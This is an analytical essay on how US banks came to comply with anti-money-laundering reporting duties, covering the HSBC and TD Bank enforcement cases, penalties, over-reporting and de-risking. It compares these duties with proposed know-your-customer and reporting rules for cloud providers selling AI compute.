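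## How banks were made to check their customers

US banks have had to report on their customers since the 1970s, so their history can show how companies behave once such a duty has become routine. BIS's remote-access rule was weeks old in early December 2026, too new to show this. Many banks largely ignored their reporting duty for more than a decade, and at least one large bank was still neglecting it in 2023.

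### What a bank has to do

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 because criminals and tax evaders were moving cash through banks without leaving a usable record. When a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash, the bank must report it to the Treasury within 15 days and name both the person who carried out the transaction and the account holder. The bank does not have to judge whether the customer is honest.

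Banks have filed suspicious activity reports (SARs) on a standard form since 1996. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) is the Treasury office that enforces the Bank Secrecy Act. According to its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), a bank must file a SAR on transactions of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they involve criminal money, evade the reporting rules or have no apparent lawful purpose. Because of the words "has reason to suspect", a bank can break the rule by missing something it should have noticed.

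After the attacks of 11 September 2001, section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act required the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying customers. Since October 2003 a bank has had to collect a new customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number, and verify enough of this to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. BIS used the same reasonable-belief test in its 2024 cloud proposal.

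A criminal could still open an account through a shell company without naming its owners, because banks had no general duty to ask who owned their corporate customers. FinCEN created that duty with a beneficial-ownership rule in 2016, which banks had to follow from May 2018, 48 years after the Bank Secrecy Act. They must identify everyone who owns at least 25 percent of a corporate customer, and one person who controls it.

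Banks must also run an anti-money-laundering program. The Justice Department's *Statement Of Facts* in the TD Bank case lists its five parts: internal controls, a responsible officer, staff training, independent testing and continuing checks on customers. A bank without a working program breaks the law even if no criminal ever uses the bank. It can't defend itself by saying that it never looked, a defense a cloud provider might have had under the 2024 rule on reporting training runs.

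### From an alert to a police file

Suppose a jewellery wholesaler deposits $90,000 in cash on three days running and sends the money abroad each afternoon. The bank's software checks the wholesaler's transactions against a set of rules called scenarios. One scenario might detect large cash deposits within five days, and another might detect money that leaves as soon as it arrives. A match produces an alert. A teller who finds the deposits odd can also send an internal referral.

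An analyst then compares the deposits with what the wholesaler told the bank about its business. If he can't explain them, he passes the case to an investigator, who studies the account's history and decides whether to report it. The bank generally has 30 days to file the report after it detects the suspicious facts. It also files a cash report for each of the three deposits.

FinCEN stores the report in a database that federal, state and local investigators can search. A detective who already suspects the wholesaler may find it there and learn where the money went. In many districts, prosecutors and agents also meet to read new reports and pick out cases. They can ask the bank for its supporting documents and then subpoena the account records to use in court, while the report itself stays confidential.

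Analysts' time is a large part of the cost. A lower threshold produces more alerts and requires more people to read them, so a bank's compliance budget partly determines how much it notices.

### Examiners, legal protection and personal liability

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps resident examiners at the largest ones. These examiners read internal audits, inspect customer files and test whether the bank's monitoring works, so a large bank can't expect to hide a serious weakness for long. But examiners usually begin by telling the bank to fix the problem, and their findings are normally confidential, so the bank may go years without a fine or bad publicity.

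In 1992 Congress protected banks from lawsuits by customers they report and barred banks from telling those customers about the reports. Someone who deliberately reveals a suspicious activity report can go to prison. These rules help banks commercially, because a customer who never learns of a report can't leave over it or sue. BIS could not have offered cloud providers equivalent protection from the Stored Communications Act without legislation from Congress.

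The 1992 law also requires the OCC to begin a hearing on ending a national bank's charter if a court convicts the bank of money laundering. No large bank has lost its charter this way. Regulators more often threaten a bank's growth, since it needs their approval for mergers and new branches. In May 2023 TD abandoned its $13.4 billion purchase of First Horizon, a US bank, saying it did not know when regulators would approve the deal. The Wall Street Journal reported that regulators were concerned about how TD handled suspicious transactions.

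Individuals can also be liable. In 2014 FinCEN fined Thomas Haider, the former chief compliance officer of the money-transfer company MoneyGram, $1 million. He settled in 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money-transfer companies. In 2020 Michael LaFontaine, a former chief operational risk officer at U.S. Bank, agreed to pay $450,000. Such cases are rare. They give compliance officers a reason to ask for more staff, but put less pressure on the executives who refuse.

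### Fifteen years of weak filing

Banks and civil-liberties groups challenged the Bank Secrecy Act in court, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1974. Enforcement remained weak for another decade. In February 1985 the Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report about $1.2 billion in cash shipments to and from foreign banks, and was fined $500,000. It had also exempted companies linked to a local crime family from cash reporting.

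Dozens of other banks then admitted to the Treasury that they had also failed to file reports. The fine was too small to frighten a large bank, so they were presumably more worried about prosecution and publicity. Congress made money laundering itself a crime in 1986, and from 1987 regulators required banks to have compliance programs.

| Year | Bank | US penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Bank of Boston | $0.5 million |
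| 2004 | AmSouth | $50 million |
| 2010 | Wachovia | $160 million |
| 2012 | HSBC | $1.92 billion |
| 2014 | JPMorgan Chase | $2.05 billion |
| 2018 | U.S. Bancorp | $613 million |
| 2024 | TD Bank | $3.09 billion |

Some of these totals also cover other offences, such as HSBC's breaches of sanctions. It still took more than 40 years for penalties to reach a billion dollars.

### HSBC, 2012

HSBC's American bank handled wire transfers for its sister bank, HSBC Mexico, and bought physical dollars from it. The Justice Department described the American bank's conduct in its *Statement of Facts* (2012), and HSBC accepted that account. From 2006 until May 2009, the American bank rated Mexico in its lowest risk category, despite public warnings about drug money. It failed to properly monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC Mexico and more than $9.4 billion in physical dollars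 it bought. Some traffickers brought their money to HSBC Mexico in boxes built to fit the tellers' windows.

Prosecutors said HSBC had helped criminals launder at least $881 million in drug proceeds, according to Courthouse News. HSBC also admitted falsifying the records of New York financial institutions, in a case about payments for sanctioned clients, including some in Iran and Sudan (Manhattan District Attorney's Office, *District Attorney Vance Announces $375 Million Settlement with HSBC Bank*, 2012).

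The OCC had known about many of the weaknesses. A US Senate subcommittee reported in July 2012 that examiners had raised at least 83 matters with HSBC's American bank over about five years, yet the OCC took no formal action until 2010. The examiners were good at finding problems, but HSBC had learned that it could tolerate their criticism.

In 2012, HSBC agreed to pay $1.921 billion and accept an outside monitor. It forfeited $1.256 billion to the Justice Department and paid $500 million to the OCC and $165 million to the Federal Reserve, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *HSBC to Pay $1.9 Billion, Gets Monitor and Prosecution Deferred*. Prosecutors filed four felony charges but agreed to drop them if HSBC kept to a five-year deferred prosecution agreement, and they dropped them in December 2017. They charged no HSBC executive over the laundering.

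At the press conference, Lanny Breuer, who led the department's Criminal Division, said the government did not want HSBC to collapse or thousands of people to lose their jobs. A 2016 report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee found that the department's money-laundering section had recommended prosecution, but that department leaders, including Attorney General Eric Holder, overruled it because they feared the effect on the financial system. A money-laundering conviction would have put the bank's US charter at risk, and this penalty, the harshest in the law, made the department less willing to prosecute.

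### TD Bank, 2024

TD Bank, the American subsidiary of Canada's Toronto-Dominion, is the tenth-largest bank in the United States. In 2013, FinCEN and the OCC fined it $37.5 million for failing to report suspicious activity connected with a Florida lawyer's Ponzi scheme. Yet between 2014 and late 2022 the bank added no monitoring scenarios and removed at least nine.

TD Bank's software did not check nearly all domestic electronic transfers between banks, most checks and many other transactions. TD admitted in the Justice Department's statement that from January 2018 to April 2024 the software left out 92 percent of transactions by number and 74 percent by value. Those transactions totaled $18.3 trillion. Most were presumably harmless, but the bank had no automatic way to find the harmful ones.

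After TD began offering Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, it added Zelle payments to two of the scenarios it did run, which flagged deposits above $10,000 or transfers above $9,000 within five days. But a personal customer could send no more than $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days, so the scenarios caught almost nothing.

TD Bank's managers expected every department to keep its costs level from year to year, a policy they called the "flat cost paradigm". TD spent less on its US anti-money-laundering program in fiscal 2021 than in fiscal 2018, while its profits rose by about 26 percent. The two executives in charge of the program praised themselves in their performance reviews for staying within budget. According to FinCEN, TD knew it was spending about a tenth as much as its peers.

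Three money-laundering networks moved about $670 million through the bank. Da Ying Sze ran the largest. He deposited cash in other people's accounts, sometimes more than $1 million in a day, and gave bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. At least one employee recognized the activity as money laundering, answering "oh it 100% is" when a colleague asked how it was not.

Tellers recognised the crime, and several employees sent internal referrals about Sze. But the team that read them was understaffed and told branches to stop sending repeat referrals on some customers, including his network. The bank also filed 564 cash reports that left out his name. It eventually reported some of the network's activity as suspicious, but left Sze out of those reports too.

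A second network, posing as a jewellery business, deposited more than $122 million in cash in an account that never set off an alert. TD had switched off a monitoring scenario in about 2011 that would have produced about 161 alerts. In the third scheme, five employees helped launderers withdraw $39 million from cash machines in Colombia. Compliance staff had recommended countermeasures in 2019, but the bank dropped them because they might annoy customers and require more staff.

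In October 2024 TD Bank became the first US bank to plead guilty to a conspiracy that included money laundering, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). The plea was under the general conspiracy law, so it apparently did not trigger the mandatory charter hearing. The bank's parent company pleaded guilty to failing to keep an adequate anti-money-laundering program and to file accurate cash reports. The Justice Department had charged more than two dozen people, including two TD insiders.

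TD Bank's criminal and civil penalties totaled $3.09 billion, Banking Dive reports. The criminal fine was $1.43 billion. The Bank Secrecy Act allows a fine of up to $500,000 for each day a bank lacks a working anti-money-laundering program. *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks Announcing TD Bank's Guilty Plea* states that the Justice Department had never before sought that maximum. The department counted every day from January 2014 to October 2023, which gives about $1.8 billion. A 20 percent reduction for TD's partial cooperation brings that very close to the actual fine.

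### The cap on TD's assets

The OCC also barred TD's American banks from growing beyond their total assets on 30 September 2024, about $434 billion. If the banks miss deadlines for fixing the program, the OCC may order them to cut assets by up to 7 percent, and by another 7 percent for each further year, according to the OCC's *Fact Sheet* (2024). The banks also need the OCC's approval to open branches, and the board must justify its compliance spending before the bank pays a dividend.

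TD's main American bank earned about $2.3 billion in 2023 on $367 billion of assets, a return of 0.63 percent. At that rate, cutting the cap by 7 percent would remove about $30 billion of assets and $190 million of yearly profit. Unlike a fine, a growth limit gets more expensive the longer a bank takes to comply. It also lets a regulator penalize a large bank without risking its closure, a risk prosecutors had felt unable to take with HSBC.

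TD reduced the cap's effect by shrinking. By July 2025 it had cut its US assets to $386 billion, leaving $48 billion of room to grow, according to Bloomberg's *TD Aims for Growth at US Banking Unit Despite Asset Cap*. Even lowering the cap by 7 percent would have left it above TD's US assets. The cap still cost TD something, because the bank made this room by selling or closing some less profitable business.

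TD spent $561 million repairing its US program in fiscal 2026 and expected to spend another $350 million to $400 million the following year (MarketBeat's *What Toronto Dominion Bank (TD) Said on Its Q4 Earnings Call*). It planned to open 100 US branches by the end of 2028, subject to approval.

### The penalties and the banks' profits

| | HSBC | TD |
|---|---|---|
| Main years of misconduct | 2006–2010 | 2014–2023 |
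| US penalties | $1.92 billion | $3.09 billion |
| Whole group's profit after tax in those years | about $60 billion | about $87 billion |
| Penalties as a share of that profit | 3.2% | 3.6% |

The profits come from the two groups' annual reports, with TD's converted at about 1.29 Canadian dollars to the US dollar. They include all the banks' legitimate business worldwide. HSBC's North American business lost money in 2008 and 2009. For TD's main American bank alone, the penalties equalled about 16 months of profit at the 2023 rate. If it earned that much in each of the ten years, the penalties equalled about 13 percent of its profit over the period.

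A better comparison would be with the money each bank made or saved by breaking the law, but nobody has published those figures. TD's penalties exceeded its savings only if it saved less than about $310 million a year by neglecting the program. That seems likely, though far from certain, given what it later spent on repairing the program. TD also had the savings years before it paid the penalties. The repairs, the cap and the failed merger make it much more likely that TD lost money overall.

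### Evidence on deterrence

Researchers can't easily measure whether penalties reduce money laundering, because they don't see the transactions that banks miss. In *Financial penalties and bank performance*, Köster and Pelster (2017) studied 671 penalties of many kinds against 68 listed banks between 2007 and 2014. Penalties reduced pre-tax profits but had no clear effect on after-tax profits, because banks could deduct some of the penalties. Banks with larger penalties also had higher share returns. Köster and Pelster thought that investors were relieved to see cases closed, and that the penalties may have been smaller than the gains from misconduct.

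There is better evidence that deposits change when banks have to check them. In *Drug Money and Bank Lending*, Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams studied a stricter anti-money-laundering system that Colombia introduced in 2008. Deposits fell in towns with a lot of drug trafficking. The study measures the effect of the new checks, so it doesn't show that fines would have had the same effect.

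Elöd Takáts pointed out in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that a bank that fears a fine for failing to report can protect itself by reporting almost everything, which makes its reports less useful. A rise in filings after a large penalty therefore doesn't prove that banks have become better at finding criminals.

The two cases suggest that an earlier penalty did little by itself to improve a bank's monitoring. TD's $37.5 million fine in 2013 was small, and the bank kept neglecting the same monitoring system. Penalties on other banks did not help much either. In 2018 a TD executive assured colleagues that the bank tested its alert thresholds, unlike another US bank that prosecutors had just punished. By then TD had largely stopped testing them. HSBC's much larger penalty did not fully fix its monitoring. In 2021 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined it £63.9 million for weak transaction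 monitoring between 2010 and 2018.

Both banks hired large numbers of compliance staff after investigators or regulators had started to press them, but before they paid the main penalties. HSBC's American bank went from 92 full-time anti-money-laundering employees in January 2010 to about 880 in May 2012. TD nearly doubled its compliance staff in the six months to May 2024. The fines could still have mattered, because the banks may have hired staff to reduce the coming penalty. But the banks were responding to a close and specific threat, and years of ordinary criticism from examiners had not led them to hire on this scale.

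Some banks did more without reaching that point. TD's own staff noted in 2019 that other banks had blocked the Colombian cash-machine scheme and that the launderers were coming to TD instead. Sze also tried several banks and found TD the most permissive. The other banks' checks worked well enough to drive criminals away, but the criminals could still launder money through TD. Similarly, a cloud provider that screened less than its competitors would probably attract the customers they refused.

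### Changes to enforcement in 2025 and 2026

US regulators have since eased several of these duties. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted American companies from reporting their owners to a federal register, which removed a source banks could have used to check what customers told them. In October 2025 FinCEN and the bank regulators said banks did not have to record why they had decided not to file a suspicious activity report, which saves banks work but leaves examiners less to check.

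In May 2025 the Justice Department's Criminal Division also changed its approach, promising not to prosecute companies that report their own crimes, cooperate fully and fix the causes, unless there are aggravating circumstances. It also told prosecutors to use outside monitors more sparingly. The promise gives banks a reason to look for their own violations, but having fewer monitors would make it harder to confirm that they have fixed them.

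In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a larger change to banks' programs. Once a bank had properly set up its program, FinCEN would generally act against the bank only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry the program out. Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026) notes that FinCEN's director described a similar policy in 2014, but the proposal would write it into the rules. Bank regulators would generally have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking significant action, according to Pillsbury. The Federal Reserve did not join the other bank regulators' matching proposal (Mondaq's *Modernizing AML/CFT*). FinCEN does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026.

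Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said banks had been measured by their paperwork rather than by whether they stopped criminals. He has a point, since TD had qualified staff and written policies that looked adequate. TD's failures would surely still count as systemic. The danger comes earlier, when an old list of risky countries or a delayed software project looks like a minor lapse and the bank can still fix it cheaply. FinCEN also wants to trust banks to judge their own risks, although TD used its judgement to save money.

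On 13 February 2026 FinCEN stopped requiring banks to identify a company's owners again each time the company opened another account (Flashner's *FinCEN Eases Beneficial Ownership Verification Requirements* (2026)). A bank must still check when the company first becomes a customer, when it learns something that casts doubt on its records, or when its own risk procedures call for it. In May, however, President Trump ordered regulators to propose stricter customer checks, partly to find people working without legal permission (National Law Review's *New Executive Order Calls for Stricter Vetting by Financial Institutions* (2026)).

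FinCEN's resulting proposal of November 2026 would make the February relief permanent and specify what information banks must collect about each owner (Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026)). It would also confirm that banks may ask for more. A company that changes hands after opening its first account could then open others without a new check, if it confirms that the old information is still correct and the bank has no reason to doubt it.

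## What bank reporting produced, and how far the comparison holds

Banks, other businesses and some individuals filed about 28.7 million reports under the Bank Secrecy Act in the year to September 2025. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), 4.8 million of them were suspicious activity reports (SARs), 12 percent more than three years earlier. Another 21.5 million covered cash transactions above $10,000.

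### How much of it investigators use

*Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that law enforcement agencies looked at about 5.4 percent of the cash reports in FinCEN's search system between 2014 and 2023. That figure excludes searches that some agencies run on their own downloaded copies of the whole database.

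The criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) publish the most useful figures on how cases begin. In fiscal 2025, 11.7 percent of their new investigations started from a Bank Secrecy Act filing, and nearly nine in ten of those started from a SAR. But in 88.6 percent of new cases, FinCEN's database held at least one filing on the main suspect. Reports seem to help more with investigating people already under suspicion than with finding new suspects. The 88.6 percent figure overstates the reports' importance, though, because anyone who runs a cash business has cash reports on file.

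Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, estimates that the reports started only about 275 IRS investigations in the year. He assumes 2,631 investigations in total, but 11.7 percent of that is about 308, not 275. His figure matches the number that began with a suspicious activity report (SAR). Both numbers are tiny compared with the millions of reports, but they cover only one agency and exclude cases in which a report helped later.

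FinCEN's fiscal 2025 figures for the FBI include 5,957 arrests and 2,795 convictions of people tied to reports, but not the number of investigations that a report started. Reports were linked to 38.8 percent of active investigations into complex financial crime and 15.1 percent of those into international terrorism, though a link doesn't show that the report helped. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that agencies largely do not collect data on how they use the reports or how the reports affect cases.

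Investigators value the system. In a survey of six federal agencies for GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), more than 72 percent of staff had used the reports between 2015 and 2018. Local police used them much less, and 21 of the 50 largest local departments had no direct access to the database. GAO estimated that only 4 to 8 percent of state and local departments asked anyone to search it for them in 2018.

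### What the reports cost

Anthony compares the reports with compliance costs of $59 billion a year, a figure from a company that sells compliance services. GAO instead calculated the direct compliance costs of 11 banks and credit unions in 2018.

| Cost | Range at the 11 banks |
|---|---|
| Checking one new customer | $5 to $44 |
| Filing one cash report | $3 to $12 |
| Producing one SAR, including monitoring | about $300 to $18,000 |
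| Whole program, as a share of operating expenses | about 0.6% at the three largest, 2% at the three smallest |

Most of what banks spend on suspicious activity reports (SARs) goes to reviewing activity they don't end up reporting. One bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts, investigated 60 and filed nine reports. Across the banks studied, monitoring and investigating accounted for about 83 percent of the cost, and filling in the form for about 7 percent.

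The two largest banks in the sample spent $499 and $1,325 per SAR. If those figures held for all 4.8 million SARs, the national total would be between $2.4 billion and $6.4 billion a year. This range is only a rough guide because GAO did not choose a representative sample. GAO also did not assess how well the banks' programs worked, so a low cost may reflect neglected monitoring.

Checking a new customer cost the banks $15 on average, compared with the $39 that BIS assumed for cloud providers and the $500 to $4,500 that the Internet Infrastructure Coalition quoted. The banks took about half an hour for a personal account and over an hour for a business. BIS assumed only 20 minutes, but its estimate was higher because it priced that time at a manager's rate of $118 an hour. The $15 excludes software, and a cloud provider checking foreign companies would have harder cases than a local credit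 union. Still, the bank evidence suggests that BIS's figure was reasonable for simple customers.

### How much criminal money the system stops

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion worldwide in 2009, and that governments probably seized or froze around 0.2 percent of it. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) puts the effect of anti-money laundering policy as a whole on criminal finances at less than 0.1 percent.

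These estimates are weak. Nobody can count laundered money, and the FBI's 2001 estimate of the world total ran from $600 billion to $1.5 trillion, so the same seizures could look two and a half times as effective at the low end as at the high end. Seizures also include money that police found without a bank's help. Most importantly, a seizure rate leaves out crimes that people gave up because banks had become harder to use. The Colombian study of deposits in drug-trafficking towns suggests this can happen.

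FinCEN can count recoveries more exactly in a program that tries to freeze stolen money before it disappears abroad. In fiscal 2025 victims and their banks reported losses of $362.6 million, and FinCEN's partners froze half of that amount. But those cases start with a victim who knows about the theft, so they are weak evidence of how well banks detect crime on their own.

### Reporting too much

Takáts's warning that a bank afraid of fines reports almost everything rests on a formal model, which he had already set out in a 2006 working paper version of his 2011 article. In the model, a bank examines a transfer and judges, imperfectly, how suspicious it is. The bank then files a report or stays silent, but a short report can't convey the degree of suspicion. The government fines the bank if it later proves laundering that the bank did not report. If the bank reports an innocent customer, it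 bears only the expense of the paperwork.

A bank that wants to keep its costs down will therefore report a transfer whenever

**q · d · F > c**

where *q* is the chance that the transfer is laundering, *d* is the chance that the government discovers unreported laundering, *F* is the fine and *c* is the cost of a report.

Suppose a bank sees 1,000 unusual transfers, of which 50 are laundering, and its staff judge 90 percent of each kind correctly. They flag 140 transfers as suspicious, 45 of which are laundering. Five of the 860 that look innocent are also laundering, a rate of about 0.6 percent. If the government discovers 1 percent of unreported laundering and a report costs $500, the bank will not report the innocent-looking transfers as long as the fine is below $8.6 million.

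Above that amount, a bank is better off reporting all 1,000 transfers. Investigators with time for 100 cases would have found about 32 crimes if the bank had reported only the 140 suspicious transfers. When it reports all 1,000, they find about five, as many as if they had picked transfers at random without any reports.

The fine can also be too small. If examining each transfer costs $20, a bank facing a fine below $200,000 saves money by examining none. TD, which left most of its transactions unmonitored, resembles the bank in this case. Takáts points out that the bank is an informant here and that too large a fine makes its information less useful, whereas Becker had argued for large fines because they deter crime cheaply.

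His evidence comes from the United States between 1996 and 2004. FinCEN's fines for failing to file SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks and similar institutions increased their filings by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after 2001. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005, FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports on harmless transactions to protect themselves.

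That fits the model, but national totals over eight years can't establish it. Prosecutions began to fall before FinCEN imposed its first such fines, although other penalties had been rising since 1996. After September 2001, prosecutors may also have had more urgent work. Unlike the reports in the model, a real SAR includes a written account of what the bank saw.

How investigators use the database also limits the damage from useless reports. A detective searching for a suspect's name is barely hindered by a million useless reports on other people. Those reports do more harm to officials who read new filings to look for cases, but the IRS figures suggest that searches for a known suspect are much more common.

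There is also evidence that pressure can improve reporting. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used confidential Italian data to compare the reports banks filed before and after inspections. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially if the authorities followed up, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. An inspector can look at the cases a bank dismissed, whereas a bank that is fined learns only that it missed one.

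Takáts proposed three remedies. The government could lower fines, promise banks with a good record that it would not fine them for a certain period, or charge a fee for each report. In the example, a $500 fee would double the cost of a report, so it would take a higher fine, $17.2 million, to make the bank start reporting everything. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole, so that banks paid for careless reports without becoming poorer on average. The danger is that a fee would also discourage reporting by a bank that already reported too little.

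His model also implies that fines should fall when the government investigates harder. If the chance of discovery in the example doubled to 2 percent, the bank would start reporting everything once the fine reached $4.3 million.

### Training runs as a reporting problem

Takáts contrasts SARs, which depend on a bank's judgement, with cash reports, which are required above a set amount. An official can check afterwards whether a bank filed every cash report it was required to file. A duty to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations would be closer to a cash report, though a provider would have to estimate the number of operations. The 2024 proposal was closer to a SAR because it set no threshold and covered transactions that "could result" in a dangerous model. It seemed to encourage defensive filing, since it carried a heavy penalty for failing to report a covered transaction and none for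 reporting too many.

However, unlike a bank, a cloud provider could lose a customer by reporting on it. SARs are secret, but a developer might well learn of a training report, especially if the provider had to ask the developer for details. Losing the $139 million contract in the earlier example would cost a provider about $42 million. If a report raised the chance of that loss by one percentage point, its expected cost would be $420,000, more than 800 times the $500 in the bank example. This risk discourages reporting as a very high fee per report would, so providers seem more likely to report too little than too much.

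Even if providers over-reported, officials could probably handle the volume. If there were 20 reportable runs a year and providers reported ten other customers for each, officials would receive 220 reports. BIS allowed 20 staff hours per notification, so reading them all would take 4,400 hours a year, or about two people working full time.

The Treasury set the threshold for cash reports at $10,000 in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. Adjustment would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023. GAO calculated that an adjusted threshold would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. A compute threshold would go out of date much faster. If the compute behind leading models doubles every year, the slower of the two rates that Egan and Heim reported, a fixed compute threshold would fall about as far behind in three years as the cash threshold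 did in fifty.

Depositors responded to the cash rule by splitting large sums into smaller ones. In 1987 the Treasury required banks to add up each customer's transactions for the day, and splitting deposits to avoid a report is now a crime in itself. A compute rule could forbid developers from spreading a run across providers to stay below the threshold. Each provider would still see only its own share of the run, but the developer's staff would take a legal risk by splitting it.

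### De-risking

De-risking means refusing a whole class of customers because checking them costs more than they bring in. The banks in GAO's 2020 study generally did not charge customers for compliance, but they limited some higher-risk products and services to keep compliance costs down.

Money transmitters, which send migrants' wages home, are among the customers most affected. In a World Bank survey published in 2015, 28 percent of responding transmitters said they could no longer get banking services. That February, Merchants Bank of California, which had handled most transfers from the United States to Somalia, closed the accounts of the companies making those transfers.

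Charities have had similar trouble. The Charity & Security Network, which represents nonprofits, reported in 2017 that two-thirds of US charities working abroad had problems with banks. Most of these were delays, fees or extra paperwork, and only about 6 percent had lost an account.

Large banks also cut back on correspondent accounts, through which foreign banks make international payments. Tara Rice, Goetz von Peter and Codruta Boar of the Bank for International Settlements found in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (2020) that the number of active correspondents fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. The value of payments rose over the same period, so a lack of business doesn't explain the fall. Banks withdrew most from countries with weak controls on illicit money.

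This last result makes it hard to say how much of the retreat was harmful. A bank that leaves a country where it can't check anyone is doing roughly what regulators want. Some accounts were unprofitable. Transmitters that had lost an account were presumably also more likely to answer the World Bank's survey. But honest customers lost their accounts along with the others, and some of their money probably moved to informal networks that leave no proper records.

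In cloud computing, the equivalent customers would be small and foreign. At a 30 percent margin, a $39 check uses up the profit on $130 of sales. A provider could respond by ending free trials in some countries, asking for a deposit, or refusing individual customers from places where documents are hard to verify. Students and small companies in poor countries would be most likely to suffer. The provider would lose almost no revenue, so it would have little reason to look for a less restrictive solution. The refused customers could go to a local reseller or a foreign provider, where US investigators could see less of their activity.

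The November 2026 rule on remote access has already had a similar effect on larger customers, because chip sellers told neoclouds to drop Chinese companies that the rule would have allowed them to serve. Neoclouds may next turn away companies with a single Chinese investor. If a neocloud has to trace that investor through several holding companies for a $50,000 contract, it may prefer another customer, particularly while chips are scarce.

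### Changes to reporting in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have tried to reduce defensive filing without raising the official thresholds. In October 2025 FinCEN and the bank regulators told banks that they need not report a customer merely for making cash transactions close to $10,000. The STREAMLINE Act, which senators introduced the same month, would raise the cash threshold to $30,000 and the main SAR threshold from $5,000 to $10,000. GAO estimated in 2020 that doubling both thresholds would have removed 65 percent of cash reports in 2018 but only 21 percent of SARs. Industry groups supported such changes, while law enforcement agencies feared losing evidence.

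The consultancy K2 Integrity says FinCEN's April 2026 proposal on bank programs would leave the requirements for SARs and cash reports unchanged. But the proposal accepts that a program can be effective without preventing every minor misuse, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. A bank that believed this would have less reason to report harmless transfers, so the proposal resembles Takáts's promise not to fine banks with a good record. Takáts meant the promise for banks that report well, however, and FinCEN would have to check that a bank deserved it.

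The Treasury has also begun to ask what compliance costs. Orrick (2026), a law firm, reports that the Treasury will first survey money services businesses, such as money transmitters, and may then survey other companies outside banking. The Treasury has promised not to use the answers for enforcement, which should encourage honesty, but companies that hope for lighter rules may still overstate their costs.

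Other changes reduce what the government receives. FinCEN postponed SAR duties for investment advisers until January 2028. GAO found that the March 2025 exemption from the federal register of company owners covered about 99 percent of the companies that had been due to report. Searches by the six agencies in a trial of the register had already dropped in October 2024 and generally stayed low until March 2026, and three of the agencies left the trial.

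### Banks and cloud providers compared

Egan and Heim took the idea of KYC for AI compute from banking, and so did Microsoft in its 2023 blueprint. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also compared cloud providers to banks, citing banks' costs to oppose the 2024 proposal. But it rejected an important part of the comparison by arguing that cloud providers cannot monitor the work their customers run.

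| Feature | Banks | Cloud providers | Compliance by cloud providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who matter | Millions | Few for large training runs, millions for hacking | Easier for AI |
| Size of each customer | Usually a small part of income | Sometimes a large part | Easier to check, harder to refuse |
| Supervisor | Resident examiners at the largest | No regular examiner | Harder |
| Licence | A charter that regulators can restrict | No operating licence, but some need export licences | Harder |
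| Foreign competitors | Follow similar rules and need dollars | Few similar rules, but many need US chips | Harder for ordinary computing |
| Concentration | Thousands of banks | A few very large providers | Easier to watch, harder to punish |
| Misuse in the records | Payments visible, their purpose often hidden | Amount of computing visible, purpose often hidden | Easier for size, harder for use |
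| Ownership ties | Limited by law | Large stakes in some customers | Harder |

**Number and size of customers.** Egan and Heim argue that a few rich providers would be checking a few rich customers, which is the best reason to expect cloud checks to work better than banks' checks. A bank has to use software and overworked analysts to find one launderer among millions of depositors. A provider could assign a lawyer to every customer capable of a reportable run. This advantage disappears for checks against hackers, who can rent small machines like anyone else.

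The bank cases are a poor guide to how cloud providers will treat large customers, which are harder to refuse. TD neglected its monitoring mainly to save money on staff and software, and the criminals' business was trivial for a bank of its size. A cloud provider would save little by neglecting checks on its largest customers, but it could lose a great deal by acting on what they find. US law also limits a bank's dependence on any one borrower. A national bank generally can't lend more than 15 percent of its capital to a single customer without good collateral, and no such limit applies to cloud contracts. Oracle's lease to Tencent is a better test of whether a provider will act against a large customer than the TD case.

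Between 2015 and 2018, regulators cited about 23 percent of the banks they supervised each year for violating the Bank Secrecy Act, according to GAO. Few of these violations were failures of the whole program, so examiners were catching many small problems. FinCEN lists only three civil penalties for fiscal 2025, among some 335,000 institutions and other filers, so penalties alone would hardly ever reach an ordinary bank. The Italian evidence suggests that inspections make reports better, but cloud providers have no equivalent of the bank examiner.

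Unlike a bank, a cloud company does not need a charter to operate in the United States. This difference matters less than it might seem, because US regulators have never revoked a large bank's charter for money laundering. Their more useful power is to stop a bank from growing, as the OCC did with TD. BIS can similarly limit a foreign data center's growth by making it harder to buy chips. It has much less power over an American provider that installs its chips in the United States, because those chips need no export licence.

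**Foreign competitors.** Most countries have promised to follow the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Foreign banks also need access to dollars, and FinCEN can cut them off. It took this action against Cambodia's Huione Group in October 2025. A customer who dislikes an American bank's questions will therefore often face similar questions abroad.

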